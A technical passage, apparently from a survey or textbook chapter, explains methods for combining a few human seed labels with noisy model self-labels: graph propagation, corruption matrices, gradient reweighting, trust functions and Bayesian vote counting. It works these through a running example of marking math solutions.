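A seed partly supports its own label, because the label spreads to unlabelled neighbours and their scores then flow back to the seed as if they were separate evidence. The filter that de Aquino Afonso and Berton propose removes this self-influence. The matrix (I − αS)⁻¹ gives the influence of each example on every other, with each example's influence on itself on the diagonal. Setting the diagonal to zero gives the score each seed would have received if nobody had labelled it. The filter finds the seed whose label conflicts most with this score, removes that label and its influence, and repeats the search. It can also suggest a replacement label or send the case to a specialist.

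On ISOLET, the filter corrected most of the wrong seeds but improved the predicted labels of the unlabelled recordings much less, except when 60% of the seeds were wrong. The wrong labels were random, so averaging over several seeds already cancelled many of them. Systematic errors would be harder to catch because the wrong seeds would agree with one another.

The experiment also gave the filter the exact number of wrong labels, which would not be available in practice. The filter still helped when this number was set too low, but setting it too high was riskier. When the number is unknown, de Aquino Afonso and Berton suggest a cautious threshold that removes a label only if the remaining evidence gives it a probability below about 20%. Results varied widely on smaller data sets with 30 wrong labels out of 150. At the point where 80% of the removed labels were wrong, the filter had found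 88.5% of the wrong labels on artificial images of the digit 1, but only 48.5% on photographs of objects. Whether to overturn a suspicious label should also depend on how often the examiners and the model err, which a later section covers.

### Different trust for different sources

A single α or μ treats a senior examiner's mark and a trainee's mark alike. *Modified Adsorption*, which Talukdar and Crammer presented in *New Regularized Algorithms for Transductive Learning* (2009), has separate settings for every example. It builds on an earlier algorithm, Adsorption, that works like a random walk through the graph. At each example v, one of three things happens:

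- With probability p_inj, the walk stops and returns the seed label at v.
- With probability p_cont, it moves on to a neighbour, choosing stronger links more often.
- With probability p_abnd, it stops and returns a dummy label that means "unknown".

The three probabilities add up to 1, and p_inj is zero for unlabelled examples. An example's scores are the average over many walks that start from it. A seed with p_inj = 1 always returns its own label, which is hard clamping, and lower values let its neighbours contribute. Talukdar and Crammer proved that no well-behaved cost function has Adsorption's results as its minimum, so they designed a related algorithm that does minimise such a function. The function has a fitting term in which p_inj sets each seed's weight, a smoothness term, and a third term that favours "unknown" where there is little evidence.

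A formula sets the probabilities from the graph alone. It gives a seed with three equal links a p_inj of 0.58 and a seed with thirty a p_inj of 0.88. Seeds with more links therefore get more protection, the reverse of what happens with a fixed μ. The formula doesn't depend on who supplied the label, but the method works with other probabilities, so a user could give the senior examiner's seeds a p_inj of 0.9 and the trainee's 0.5.

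With 48 labelled pages from a collection of university web pages, Modified Adsorption scored 53.7 on a measure that balances precision and recall, against 41.2 for label propagation with fixed seeds. The two methods also differ in how they treat highly connected pages and missing evidence, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of letting seed labels change. A test on product reviews suggests that the effect may be small when the seeds are reasonably accurate, since changing the overall weight of the fitting term a hundredfold moved precision only from 36.2% to 36.3%.

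Another way to set trust separately is to add nodes to the graph. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (2003), give each unlabelled example a "dongle", an extra node whose value is fixed at a separate classifier's prediction. The classifier learns from the seeds alone, so its predictions are much like a first round of self-labels. Their weight in the graph is adjustable, and the example's neighbours can outweigh them.

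Zhu and colleagues suggest doing the same with seeds that may be wrong, by moving the label from the example onto a dongle. If the link between the two has weight 1/μ, the result matches the three-neighbour calculation exactly, because the label again acts as one extra neighbour. A second examiner's mark could go on a second dongle with its own weight.

In *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to several noisy sources, each with its own dongles, while keeping the human labels fixed. One version weights each source by its estimated accuracy. This gives bad sources too much weight, because a source that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question provides no information but still gets a weight of 0.5. They also consider a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, which gives such a source no weight. A third version varies each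 source's weight by example, according to how widely its predictions scatter around the true label for that example.

They also derive a bound on the error. Let labels be 0 or 1, let y_i be the true label and f_i the final value of an unlabelled example, and let h_i be a noisy prediction attached with weight κ. Then

|f_i − y_i| ≤ [Σ_j W_ij |f_j − y_j| + Σ_j W_ij |y_j − y_i| + κ|h_i − y_i|] / (Σ_j W_ij + κ).

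The three sums in the brackets measure the neighbours' own errors, the links to examples whose true label differs, and the error of the noisy prediction. An error below 0.5 means the label is right. An example might have three neighbours of weight 1, each with an error of 0.1, and a noisy prediction with κ = 1 and an error of 0.3. If one neighbour truly belongs to the other class, the bound is (0.3 + 1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.4, so the label must be right. If two do, the bound rises to 0.65 and no longer guarantees that the label is right.

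Pukdee and colleagues chain such bounds, starting from the seeds, and find that the guarantee weakens with each step. It can weaken exponentially where more links lead away from the seeds than towards them. The chain also assumes that the seeds have no errors. A wrong fixed seed next to the example adds its full link weight to the first sum.

In the experiments, the noisy sources were hand-written rules, and 100 examples had human labels. On a YouTube data set, label propagation from the human labels alone reached only 12% of the training examples, because most of the graph had no path to a seed. Adding the rules raised coverage to about 90%. With accuracy-based weights, a classifier trained on the resulting labels scored 90.3%, compared with 82.0% without the rules and 87.4% when a standard method combined the rules without a graph. Weights that vary by example produced more accurate training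 labels than accuracy-based weights (89.5% against 84.0%) but a less accurate classifier (87.8%).

### Keeping disagreement between people

*Probabilistic Label Spreading* (Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) allows an example to have any number of human labels, including conflicting ones, whereas the sources discussed so far give each example one label. It spreads every human label separately with Zhou and colleagues' formula, adds up the scores for each class, and divides by the total. The result estimates the share of people who would choose each class. The method also measures how much evidence reached the example, which distinguishes an image that people disagree about from one that is far from any label.

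The best α fell as the number of labels grew. On a benchmark of ten image data sets, Klees and colleagues used 0.9 with one label for every ten images, 0.75 with one per image and 0.1 with ten per image. This agrees with the earlier formula, in which the best seed share rises with the number of human labels.

They prove that if similar examples have similar labels, the estimates become accurate for every example even as the number of labels per example falls to zero. For n examples with d features each, the required number of labels grows in proportion to n^(1 − 1/(2(d + 1))) log n. With the 20 features used in their experiments, the number required per example is proportional to n^(−1/42) log n, which keeps rising until n is around 10¹⁸. At realistic sizes, support for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

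In those results, the human labels made much more difference on street signs than on CIFAR-10-H. The features came from CLIP, the pretrained image model mentioned earlier, which can also classify images without any human labels from the task. CIFAR-10-H has about 50 human labels per image to check against. With one label for every ten of its images, the typical error in the estimated shares was 0.109 after tuning, compared with 0.111 for CLIP alone. On street signs, the error was 0.087, compared with 0.164 for CLIP alone.

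### When the neighbours are wrong

All of these methods depend on the links. Zhu and colleagues warn against fully trusting the graph, because W is often a poor estimate and may not reflect the distinction that people care about. The danger is greater in self-training if the similarities come from the model's own internal representations. Suppose the marking model represents solutions mainly by how fluently they read. A fluent solution that wrongly averages two speeds then sits among fluent solutions that are correct. If an examiner marks it "faulty" and its three neighbours have values of +0.9, a 1/μ of 1 moves it to +0.425, or "sound". The leave-one-out filter would flag the same seed as suspicious. The graph would thus overrule the labels that could have corrected the model, based on similarities that reproduce the model's error.

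A separately trained encoder (a model that turns inputs into lists of numbers) makes the graph more independent of the model, but the choice of encoder affects the results. Klees and colleagues compared three encoders with α at 0.9. On photographs of animals, the error was 0.065 with CLIP, 0.069 with a ResNet and 0.086 with a vision transformer. On handwritten digits, the vision transformer had the lowest error, 0.056, and the ResNet the highest, 0.074. An encoder trained on data similar to the model's may also make the same mistakes as the model.

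Similarity is less informative when there are many features. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly through a cube. In 20 dimensions, a smaller cube that holds 1% of the points must span 79% of the range in every direction, so the points inside it are hardly neighbours. Real data usually vary in fewer ways than they have features, which reduces the problem, but sharp changes of label within a small region remain difficult for these methods.

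Even a good graph can overrule a correct seed if the seed is rare. *Class mass normalization* partly remedies this by rescaling the scores so that each class's total matches its share among the seeds. This can protect a rare class, but the shares are unreliable when there are few seeds. On newsgroup articles in four classes, Zhou and colleagues found that a method with this correction did very well with four labels, one per class, but worse with ten, because the ten gave a poor estimate of the class shares. Rescaling whole classes also doesn't specifically protect an exception within a class, such as the solution that correctly averages speeds over equal times.

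Labelling more solutions like it may not help either. If three such seeds are linked to one another but each still has three neighbours at −0.9, the tipping point for all of them remains 2.7. The extra seeds help only if their links to one another replace their links to the equal-distance solutions, which requires features that distinguish equal times from equal distances. Without such features, telling the exception from a slip takes evidence from outside the graph, such as a second examiner's reading of the problem.

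## Using seed labels to learn which self-labels to trust

Seed labels can also help determine how much weight to give the model's own labels when training the student. The simplest method is to count how often the model confuses one label with another on the seed examples.

### A matrix of the model's errors

A *corruption matrix* C describes how an untrusted source distorts labels. Its entry C_ij is the probability that an example whose true label is i receives the label j. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimate this matrix from a small trusted set. Their method, Gold Loss Correction, has three steps:

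1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels alone, so that it learns to predict the label the untrusted source would give.
2. Run this classifier on the trusted examples. Its average probabilities over the examples with trusted label i form row i of C.
3. Train a new classifier on all the data. On trusted examples, use the ordinary loss. On untrusted examples, use C to convert the classifier's probabilities into a prediction of the untrusted label, and compute the loss on that prediction.

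In the marking task, suppose 400 of the 1,000 seeds are sound and 600 are faulty, including the 200 that average two rates, and the examiners made no mistakes. As before, the model marks 60% of the averaging solutions "sound" and gets 10% of the others wrong. The average probability of a "sound" mark is 0.9 for sound solutions and (200 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.1)/600, or 0.267, for faulty ones.

| True label | Model marks "sound" | Model marks "faulty" |
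|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Faulty | 0.267 | 0.733 |

If the new classifier gives a solution a probability p of being sound, it predicts a "sound" self-label with probability 0.9p + 0.267(1 − p), which is still 0.267 when p = 0. The classifier can therefore rate a group of solutions as faulty even if the model labeled about a quarter of them "sound", and the loss doesn't train it to reproduce those labels.

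The separate classifier in step 1 is useful in self-training because the teacher has usually trained on the seeds. Lee's network reproduced all 600 of its seed labels, so testing it on those seeds would have produced a matrix with no errors. A classifier that has learned only from self-labels on other examples gives a fairer estimate.

The test closest to self-training used labels from weak image classifiers, which were right 40% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 7% of the time on CIFAR-100. These are the error rates of the networks that Hendrycks and colleagues then trained:

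| Data set | Trusted share of the data | Trusted labels only | All labels, no correction | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 62.9% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.6% | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 31.3% | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 82.4% | 71.1% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 52.2% | 56.9% | 40.8% |

The networks had no pretraining, so training on the trusted labels alone was a weak baseline. With 1% of the labels trusted, the correction improved little on pooling. At the largest trusted share for each data set, an older method did slightly better (17.8% and 39.7%). That method trains a network on the trusted labels and blends its predictions with the untrusted labels.

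The weak classifiers' errors were also more random than those of typical self-labels, because Hendrycks and colleagues flattened the classifiers' probabilities and sampled labels from them, whereas self-training usually takes the most probable label. Random errors partly cancel out, which probably explains why uncorrected training did so well with mostly wrong labels.

### When errors depend on the input

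In the marking task, the model's error rate depends on both the true label and the kind of problem, but a single matrix accounts only for the true label. The model mislabels 60% of the solutions that make the mistake of averaging rates and 10% of the other faulty ones, so the average of 0.267 is wrong for both groups.

Among the averaging solutions, 60% of the self-labels are "sound". If p is the student's probability of "sound", the best fit to these labels solves 0.9p + 0.267(1 − p) = 0.6, which gives p = 0.53. So even after the correction, the student slightly favours "sound", although all these solutions are faulty. Training on the 200 seeds of this kind as well lowers p to about 0.41, so the seeds' direct effect on the loss is what makes the student narrowly favour "faulty".

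With a separate matrix for averaging solutions, p = 0 would fit the self-labels exactly, but someone would have to know that these solutions need one. If the matrix can vary freely with the input, its K² constants for K classes become K² functions of the input, as *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) adds that nobody can identify these functions without further constraints. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) supplies one such constraint by building each input's matrix as a weighted mix of a few shared matrices.

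The single matrix is still the standard choice, according to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), which notes that it has worked in practice even where errors may vary between inputs.

### Weighting a self-label by its effect on the seeds

An error rate also doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. A student may not learn some of its teacher's errors because it can't represent them. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse this for students whose predictions depend linearly on the training labels. In one example, the weak labellers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

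They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can determine how to weight several labellers. Their proof uses two situations that look identical without true labels, but the best weights for two labellers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and the reverse in the other. A few clean labels can distinguish the two situations. This supports using seed labels to test how a self-label affects the student, as well as whether the label is likely to be right.

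Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, run such a test at every training step. Let θ be the network's parameters, α the step size, ∇ℓ_i the gradient of the loss on training example i, and A_seed, as before, the average loss on the seeds. Each example in the batch starts with a weight ε_i of zero. The method calculates how fast the seed loss would fall if ε_i increased:

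u_i = −∂A_seed(θ − α Σ_j ε_j ∇ℓ_j)/∂ε_i at ε = 0, which equals α ∇A_seed · ∇ℓ_i.

Negative values become zero, and the rest are scaled to add up to 1:

w_i = max(u_i, 0) / Σ_j max(u_j, 0).

The network then takes its real step with these weights. For example, in a network with two parameters, the seed gradient might be (2, 1), and three self-labelled examples might have gradients of (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their dot products with the seed gradient are 3, 1 and −1, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The third example gets no weight because a step on it would raise the seed loss.

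This method can handle errors that depend on the input. A "sound" self-label on a solution with a careless average pushes the network in the opposite direction from the examiners' "faulty" marks on similar solutions, so it tends to lose its weight, while "sound" self-labels on other problems keep theirs. Nobody has to define the kinds of problem in advance, but the network's representation determines which solutions count as similar. Ren and colleagues show that, in a simple network, a seed label's effect on a self-label's weight depends on the similarity of the two inputs' representations at each layer, multiplied by the similarity of their error signals. A network that mainly represents fluency would therefore cause errors in this method, as it would in a graph-based one.

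How much the seeds helped depended on the kind of noise. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed at random and 1,000 clean images as seeds, the method reached 86.9% accuracy, against 68.0% for ordinary training on the noisy labels. Random weights, which used no seeds, reached 86.1%, so nearly all of the gain in that test came from the regularizing effect of uneven weights. The seeds mattered more when 40% of the labels were changed to a single "background" class. With ten clean images per class, the method reached 86.7%, compared with 69.5% for random weights. Ordinary training with early stopping, followed by fine-tuning on the clean images, came close at 85.2%.

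More seeds made little difference to the learned weights. In the background test, using just 15 clean images in total lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Ren and colleagues conclude that the seeds act more like a regularizer than a source of training data. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

Hendrycks and colleagues obtained much worse results with it. Averaged over corruption strengths from 0 to 100%, its error on CIFAR-100 was 70.0%, compared with 54.4% for no correction and 30.2% for their own method, Gold Loss Correction. On CIFAR-10, its error was 27.3%, compared with 42.6% for no correction and 6.9% for Gold Loss Correction. They generated the label errors from a fixed matrix, as Gold Loss Correction assumes, so these results don't show which method would do better on real self-labels.

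### Training the teacher on the student's results

Weights can remove a wrong self-label, but they can't replace it with a right one. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, use the seeds to change the labels themselves. The student first takes a step on the teacher's labels,

θ_S′ = θ_S − η ∇A_self,

where θ_S is the student's parameters and η is the step size. The teacher then changes its own parameters to lower A_seed(θ_S′), the updated student's loss on the seeds. Roughly, a self-label that helped the student on the seeds becomes more likely in future, and one that hurt becomes less likely.

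The student's own seed share w stays at zero until a final round of fine-tuning.

Pham and colleagues illustrate the benefit of feedback from the student with 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, six of them labelled. In a typical run, a network trained on the six labels learned a bad boundary. Ordinary self-training reproduced this boundary and misclassified half of the points, including some of the six. With the student's feedback, the teacher found the right boundary much more often.

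The method also did well on image benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it reached 96.1%, compared with 94.5% for UDA, a semi-supervised method also used in training the teacher. On ImageNet with a tenth of the labels, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9%. Its best-known result, a then-record 90.2% on ImageNet, used the full labelled training set, so it shows little about learning from a small seed set.

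### Trust scores from a model's hidden state

Another kind of evidence is a language model's *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses to predict the next one. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate from this state whether the model's answer is correct. The paper studies weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger student learns from a weaker teacher's labels.

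The teacher first answers questions from a data set with known answers. The small network, called a neural trust function, learns to predict whether each answer is right from the hidden state of the answer's last token. The teacher then labels a different data set, the trust function scores each label from 0 to 1, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

For world knowledge, the trust functions were trained on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and then scored answers on five other multiple-choice data sets. The teachers were two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the students came from the same two model families. The table gives average accuracy for four of the eight students.

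| Student | No training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from true labels for five of the eight students, better for one (OLMo2-1B) and worse for two. For OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, the teacher and student are the same model, so these two cases amount to one round of self-training with a filter.

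In the comparison with true labels, both students trained on the same number of examples, at most 2,000 per data set, so the result doesn't show that filtering can replace a large set of true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set that number by counting the teacher's correct answers, which required the true labels of the target data. They didn't use those labels to choose examples, but a practitioner without true labels would need another way to decide how many examples to keep.

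They suggest choosing a score threshold with a small labelled sample from the target data. If n sampled labels score above the threshold and a share r̂ of them are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate above that threshold is at most

r̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

To keep this bound below 10% with δ = 0.05, about 150 sampled labels must pass the threshold if all are right, and about 600 if 5% are wrong. Trying many thresholds on one sample weakens the guarantee. In the demonstration, the chosen threshold kept 16.1% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong.

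In mathematics, filtering always helped, though sometimes only slightly. Qwen3-8B scored 18.9% on AIME, a hard school competition, before training. Training on labels from the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B raised this to 26.0% without filtering and 26.6% with it, compared with 27.4% for true labels. Filtering made more difference when Gemma3-1B labelled problems for Llama3.1-8B. Unfiltered labels lowered Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while filtered labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels.

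Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a chain of models on chess puzzles, using each student as the teacher for the next, larger one. The chain started with Qwen3-0.6B, and each student trained on its teacher's filtered labels. The last student, Qwen3-14B, solved 48.2% of the test puzzles. It solved 44.1% when it learned directly from Qwen3-0.6B with the same filter, 39.1% at the end of an unfiltered chain, and 40.0% when trained on an equal number of true labels.

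Filtered labels probably beat true labels here because the filter selected better puzzles to learn from. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles from the direct transfer but replaced the teacher's moves with the reference moves, accuracy fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but randomly chosen puzzles of equal difficulty gave only 35.9%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain.

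The chain doesn't show that a model can improve for many rounds with only a few seed labels. Each new teacher has different hidden states and makes different mistakes, so it needs a newly trained trust function, and chess has plenty of labelled puzzles for that. A trust function's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct label higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On chess, the AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled examples to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

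Trust functions also failed to transfer to a new task format. On the multiple-choice data sets, a trust function trained on other multiple-choice questions had an average AUC of 0.92, while one trained on chess puzzles scored 0.56, barely better than chance. A practitioner therefore can't train one trust function on whatever labels are plentiful and expect it to work on every task.

A trust function may also partly measure how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this in a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Across questions, the hidden states alone predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.683, and a baseline using the answer's probabilities and simple features of the question reached 0.681. Adding the hidden states to that baseline raised the AUC by only about 0.05. A filter that mostly detects easy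 questions would still make the accepted labels more accurate overall, but it could accept every careless average on a problem that looks easy.

### A separate rule for each type of error

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, show that applying the same rule to all suspicious labels can work worse than applying no rule. Large language models labelled names, such as those of people, places and drugs, in four text collections, and smaller models trained on those labels. The large models missed some names, labelled some ordinary words as names, and gave some names the wrong type.

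When the small model disagrees with a word's label, the method may set that word's weight to zero, depending on a threshold based on the small model's confidence. One version applies a single threshold to every disagreement. Others act only on words the large model left unlabelled, where it may have missed a name, or only on words it labelled as names. The scores combine precision and recall and are averaged over three sets of labels per collection.

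| Collection | No reweighting | One rule for all | Possible missed names | Labelled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

The gains are modest, and the wrong rule can cancel them. In nine of the twelve sets of labels, the best rule targeted the most common type of error. The method uses no human labels, but Merdjanovska and colleagues acknowledge that finding the most common error requires a small clean set. Seed labels can serve this purpose, and it takes far fewer of them to learn that a model mostly misses names than to estimate a trust score for every word.

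### Seeds that teach misplaced trust

All methods that use seeds to learn which self-labels to trust assume that the seeds resemble the self-labeled data. The table below uses the corruption matrix to show what happens when they don't. Its last column gives the corrected probability of "sound" for solutions that carelessly average two rates, using the matrix alone, without training directly on the seeds. That probability should be 0, and without correction it would be 0.60.

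| Seed set | "Sound" marks on sound solutions | "Sound" marks on faulty solutions | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative, no errors | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Representative, 5% random errors | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| No solutions that average rates | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Examiners also pass 60% of careless averages | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Random errors in the seeds do little damage. But if the seeds contain no averaging problems, or if the examiners miss the same averaging errors as the model, the correction makes the student more confident in the wrong answer than it would be with no correction. The matrix then overstates how reliably the model detects faulty solutions, so the correction treats the model's many "sound" marks on careless averages as strong evidence that those solutions are sound.

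Easy seeds can mislead a trust function in a similar way. If every averaging problem among the seeds involves equal times, the trust function learns to give high scores to averaging two speeds. It then gives high scores to the same step on problems with equal distances, where the step is wrong.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a milder case. They trained their mathematics trust functions on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and then used them to filter answers to the harder problems of Omni-MATH. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, only 69% of the selected labels were correct, compared with 98% in the world-knowledge tests. The scores also differed from the true accuracy by 0.11 on average, rather than 0.03. The filter still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, so the change in difficulty harmed the accuracy of the scores more than the ranking.

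The effect of bad seeds is less clear for methods that learn weights from gradients. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) lists the quality and bias of the trusted set among the factors whose effects theory doesn't yet fully explain. Ghosh and Lan (2021) found in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?* that noisy seeds can work about as well as clean ones if the seed loss function, such as mean absolute error, is robust to label errors.

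With two classes, the reason is simple. If p is the probability that the network gives the true label, the absolute error is 1 − p for a correct seed and p for a wrong one. When a share e of the seeds are wrong, the average is

(1 − e)(1 − p) + ep = e + (1 − 2e)(1 − p).

A 5% error rate therefore shrinks the slope by a tenth but doesn't change its direction. But if the examiners pass 60% of the careless averages, 1 − 2e is −0.2 on those solutions, so the seeds push the network the wrong way. A robust loss can't prevent this.

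Even good seed labels may be more useful for training the model than for judging self-labels. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) compared methods for learning from noisy text labels with fine-tuning a pretrained model on the clean examples those methods used for validation. Fine-tuning did better in almost all cases, and on most data sets it could do so with more than ten clean examples per class. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) therefore counts noisy labels as useful only if they significantly improve on training with the clean labels alone. Ren and colleagues' networks had no pretraining, which made this standard easy to meet.

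The two uses also call for different seeds. A pretrained model may learn a task from a few typical examples, but learning which of its labels to trust requires examples of its mistakes. If careless averages made up 1% of all solutions, a random sample of 100 seeds would have a 37% chance of containing none. The examiners would do better to mark extra solutions from the kinds of problem where they suspect the model makes mistakes, then reweight the results to match each kind's true share when a method needs an overall error rate.

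## When the evidence should overturn a human label

When a model disagrees with a seed label, either could be wrong, and we have to judge which is more likely. On a graph, enough neighbours with a different label will override a seed label even if it is correct. Bayes' theorem gives a rule that also accounts for how often each source errs.

### Adding up votes

Suppose an examiner marks a solution "sound" and the model marks it "faulty". Assume that sound and faulty solutions are equally common, that each source errs equally often on both, and that the errors are independent. If examiners are wrong 5% of the time, a "sound" mark is 19 times as likely for a sound solution as for a faulty one (0.95/0.05). If the model is wrong 20% of the time, its "faulty" mark is 4 times as likely for a faulty solution as for a sound one (0.8/0.2). The odds that the examiner is right are therefore 19 to 4,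 a probability of about 83%.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. A vote from a source with error rate e adds

ln((1 − e)/e)

to the score of the label it supports. This is 2.94 for the examiner and 1.39 for the model, so the examiner's mark outweighs two model votes but not three. With two votes against it, the mark is 54% likely to be right (19 against 16). With three, this falls to 23% (19 against 64).

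The starting odds also matter. If 60% of solutions are faulty, as in the seed set above, two votes are enough to lower the probability from 54% to 44%. Overturning every label whose probability is below 50% gives the fewest wrong labels, but a user who considers it worse to lose a correct seed than to keep a wrong one should set a lower threshold. At the cautious 20% threshold that de Aquino Afonso and Berton suggest, even three votes would not overturn the examiner's mark.

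The model also mislabels 60% of careless averages, though its overall error rate is 20%. If three models with this weakness mark a careless average "sound", the rule, using the 20% rate, gives the examiner's correct "faulty" mark only a 23% chance of being right. With the 60% rate, the odds that each model's vote is right would be 2 to 3, so the vote would count slightly against the label it names.

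### Why repeated votes add little

Three answers from one model are not three independent votes. Once the model has answered "faulty", it will probably answer "faulty" again whether or not the solution is faulty, so the second answer barely changes the odds. A standard correction, the Kish formula, converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

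where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. In the numerical-estimation study described earlier, errors in answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91. If the marking model's errors were similar, three answers would count as 1.1 to 1.2 votes. The table uses the lower correlation and gives the approximate probability that the examiner is right.

| Model votes against the examiner | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.73 |
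|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 54% | 79% |
| 3 | 23% | 78% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 75% |
| Any number | approaches 0% | at least 74% |

By this estimate, no number of repeated answers would justify overturning the examiner's mark.

In self-training, a student that repeats its teacher's label has usually trained on that label, so agreement across three successive rounds may reflect only one judgement. A model that has trained on a seed example also can't provide independent support for that example's label.

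Using different models helps, but less than using the same number of independent ones would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any data set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed (the random starting point) did not remove the shared errors. If each of the ten models erred 20% of the time, 3.51 effective votes would be enough to overturn an examiner's mark, but two would not.

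When clues to a word's meaning conflicted, Yarowsky's program used only the most reliable one instead of adding up their votes, because the clues were far from independent. Under that rule, a human label with 19-to-1 odds of being correct outweighs any number of model votes with 4-to-1 odds. This protects correct human labels, but it also protects wrong ones, even when the model votes against them are independent.

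### Mixing the label with the model's prediction

Some training methods let the model dispute labels without any explicit count of votes. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, trained a network on a mixture of the given label and its own current prediction. The loss for one example is

−Σ_k [βt_k + (1 − β)z_k] log q_k,

where q_k is the network's probability for class k. The given label sets t_k to 1 for its class and 0 for the others, and z_k does the same for the class the network currently thinks most likely. This is the "hard" version. The "soft" version uses q_k in place of z_k.

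Suppose an examiner has marked a solution "sound" and the network gives "sound" a probability of 0.3. In ordinary training the target is 1, so the difference y − p is 0.7. With the hard version and β = 0.8, the target is 0.8 and the difference is 0.5. Training still moves the prediction towards "sound", but more weakly, and if the probability passes 0.5 the target becomes 1. A wrong label therefore stays overruled only if training on similar examples keeps the probability below 0.5.

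For handwritten digits with deliberately wrong labels, the best β was 0.8 for the hard version, which helped considerably, and 0.95 for the soft version, which helped only slightly. On photographs of facial expressions, the hard version raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%, and the soft version raised it to 85.6%. The largest gain came in detecting people in images where annotators had left some people unmarked. Average precision rose from 30.9% to 44.6%, but an existing method that ignored the network's four most confident detections reached 44.1%. The gain also mostly involved missing labels, which are easier to dispute than labels someone deliberately gave.

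The weakness of this loss is that it uses the same β for every example, however reliable the label. *L2B* (2022) argues that a fixed β doesn't stop the network from fitting wrong labels and can produce poor corrections. Reed and colleagues themselves warned that too much scepticism about labels could produce a "delusional agent".

### Testing a label on a model that has not seen it

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, look for wrong labels before the final training. Their method has four steps:

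1. Divide the labelled examples into four parts. For each part, train a model on the other three and record its probabilities, so that no model judges a label it trained on.
2. For each class, average the probability that the models give to that class on the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an example if its probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
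4. Remove the flagged examples and train on the rest, with class weights that compensate for the missing ones.

The thresholds adjust for a model that is more confident about one class than another. Suppose the model gives "sound" an average probability of 0.9 on solutions marked "sound", and "faulty" an average of 0.7 on those marked "faulty", so the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.7. A solution marked "faulty" keeps its mark if the model gives "sound" a probability of 0.8, because 0.8 is below 0.9. A solution marked "sound" loses its mark if the model gives "faulty" a probability of 0.75, because 0.75 is above 0.7.

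When the evidence is close, removing a label makes more sense than reversing it, because removal is less drastic. With odds of 19 to 16, for example, neither label deserves much weight. The method found errors in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had presumed to be error-free. It also estimated that ImageNet labels 645 images of missiles as "projectile", a broader category.

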